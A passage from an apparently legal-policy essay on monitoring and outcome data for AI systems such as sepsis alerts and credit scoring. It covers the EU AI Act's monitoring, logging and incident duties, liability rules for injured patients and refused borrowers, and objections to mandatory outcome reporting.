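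- **Provider monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or from other sources.
- **Deployer monitoring and logs (Article 26).** The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.
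- **Serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must report incidents such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A deployer that finds one must tell the provider and the authorities.
- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will distort its future inputs.

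As written, the Act goes well beyond the FDA's reporting rule, because both the provider and the deployer have to monitor the system even if nothing seems wrong. But it doesn't specify that they must monitor outcomes, so a provider might track only uptime, complaints and changes in the incoming data. The Act also doesn't require providers to publish what they find, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates.

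These duties are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the postponement of high-risk duties the amendment's most significant change. The duties for credit scoring and other listed uses moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices by 12 months to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before these dates will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The EU's separate rules for medical devices already require manufacturers to monitor their products.

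The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a targeting system like Maven without any of these duties. The US laws on civilian casualties, where they apply, concern strikes rather than software.

### Who holds the results and who must share them

| | Sepsis alert, US | Sepsis alert, EU from August 2028 | Credit score, EU from December 2027 |
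|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the outcomes | Hospital | Hospital | Bank, for approved applicants only |
| Who must monitor | Manufacturer, if the FDA has authorised the alert | Provider and hospital | Provider and bank |
| What the holder must pass on | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused | Serious incidents, and other information "where relevant" | Serious incidents, and other information "where relevant" |

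In all three cases, the organisation that holds the outcomes has a clear duty to report serious events but no clear duty to share routine results. A provider needs routine results to calculate sensitivity or positive predictive value. Under the AI Act, the provider could ask for them in its instructions for use, which the deployer has to follow, but a hospital might still object that its patients' records are confidential.

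A bank that builds its own credit score is both provider and deployer, so it has no other party to share information with. The Act also lets banks meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This option may make little difference, because ordinary monitoring covers the borrowers who got loans, as does American supervisors' guidance.

The rule on feedback loops comes closer to addressing the problem of retraining only on approved borrowers. But a bank that retrains its model once a year and releases a new version could argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 15. Even if the rule applied, it wouldn't require the bank to make exploratory loans.

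Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A borrower may default in the second year of a loan. By then, a lender that kept its logs only for the minimum period could no longer link the default to the model's output. Banks often keep records for longer under other laws. In the US, lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision.

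### What a patient must prove

Missing outcome data can weaken accountability, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for harm that can't be shown. This applies only partly to an injured patient, since she or her family knows what happened to her. But she usually lacks a record of what the software did and evidence of how it performed for other patients.

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis in a hospital that uses a sepsis alert. In an American court, her family would typically have to show that the hospital fell below the accepted standard of care, or that the software was defective, and that this probably caused her death. They would first need the log to show whether the alert fired, because the hospital might be at fault if staff ignored it, and the vendor might be at fault if it never fired. If it never fired, the family would also have to show that this was more than the occasional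 miss expected of any model. Before the Michigan test of 2021, a family suing over the Epic alert would have had no large independent study to cite.

Good outcome data can also defeat a claim. Suppose 20 of every 100 such patients die with prompt treatment and 30 die with late treatment. If the patient died after late treatment, the chance that the delay caused her death is about 10 in 30, or 33%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject the claim, even if everyone agreed that the alert had failed. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, and there the same figures would help the family's claim.

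A new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will shift some of the burden to companies. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A disclosure order is of limited use, however, when nobody collected the evidence.

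The court must also presume that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. When a company has a duty to keep records, a missing record can therefore count against the company rather than the patient.

### What a refused borrower must prove

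Someone who was wrongly refused a loan is in a weaker position. The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a loan. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. It is also generally legal to refuse a reliable borrower by honest mistake, so the borrower usually needs to show something more, such as discrimination or the use of false data.

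A woman who was refused a loan can sometimes show discrimination without any repayment records. If the bank accepted a man with the same income, debts and credit history, the two files are evidence of discrimination, whether or not she would have repaid. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, including credit decisions. These are forms of process feedback, which may be enough in a case like hers.

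Missing outcome data does much more damage when a whole group complains. Suppose a bank refuses applicants from one district twice as often as other applicants, and replies that those from the district are riskier. To disprove this, the applicants would need repayment records that don't exist. The bank lacks these records too, but doesn't need them if the law puts the burden of proof on the applicants.

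Regulators can avoid some of these problems by enforcing duties that don't depend on proof of harm. The FDA could act against a sepsis software company for having no monitoring plan, without having to find an injured patient. This approach works even when outcome data are missing, but a company could satisfy the duty with monitoring that fails to detect harm.

### Objections to mandatory outcome reporting

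The law could go further and require hospitals and lenders to report outcomes routinely. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might report each quarter how many patients the model flagged, how many developed sepsis in the flagged and unflagged groups, and how many it could not classify. Regulators could then calculate rates, which they can't do from individual complaints, and notice when one hospital's results were much worse than the rest.

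Hospitals could manage the privacy risks of a scheme like this by linking the records themselves and sending out only totals. Protecting privacy is harder when regulators want separate results for small groups. If a rural hospital had one sepsis patient of a certain age and ethnicity, a table of totals could identify her. Pooling several quarters would help, but it would delay feedback. The problem is worse for lenders, because tracing how refused applicants repaid other lenders requires data on individuals.

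Cost is a more serious objection. If 3% of patients have sepsis, as in Bayesian Health's test, a hospital that reviewed 300 random charts would find about nine cases. If the alert had caught six of the nine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. The hospital would need to review thousands of charts to get a useful estimate, and small hospitals already monitor their models less than large ones. Requiring the manufacturer to pool results from many hospitals would be cheaper, but an average can hide local failures. A reasonable compromise would be a pooled test for all hospitals and closer checks at those whose patients are unusual.

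A reporting duty can also discourage people from looking for problems. A manufacturer that must report any fault it becomes aware of has a reason not to investigate a doubtful complaint, and a hospital that audits its alerts may produce evidence for a patient's lawyer. To reduce this fear, American law generally makes a hospital's device report to the FDA inadmissible in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false. This has evidently not been enough, since only about one report in 200 comes from a healthcare facility. The protection covers the report but not the underlying facts, and it doesn't reduce the staff time or embarrassment that reporting involves.

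A duty to look for problems works better against this incentive than a duty to report the problems a company happens to notice, because failing to look then becomes a violation. The FDA's conditions for sepsis software and Article 72 of the AI Act both impose a duty to look. They would be stronger if they specified which outcomes to collect and how many cases could go unclassified. Without those requirements, a company can choose the measures least likely to reveal a problem.

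Mandatory reporting could still make good systems look bad. Successful treatment can make a correct alert look like a false alarm, and a hospital that tests more patients for sepsis will find more cases that the alert missed. If regulators ranked products on the raw numbers, manufacturers would have a reason to prefer alerts that had no effect on care. For the most widely used systems, regulators could avoid this by requiring a comparison with patients treated without the alert.
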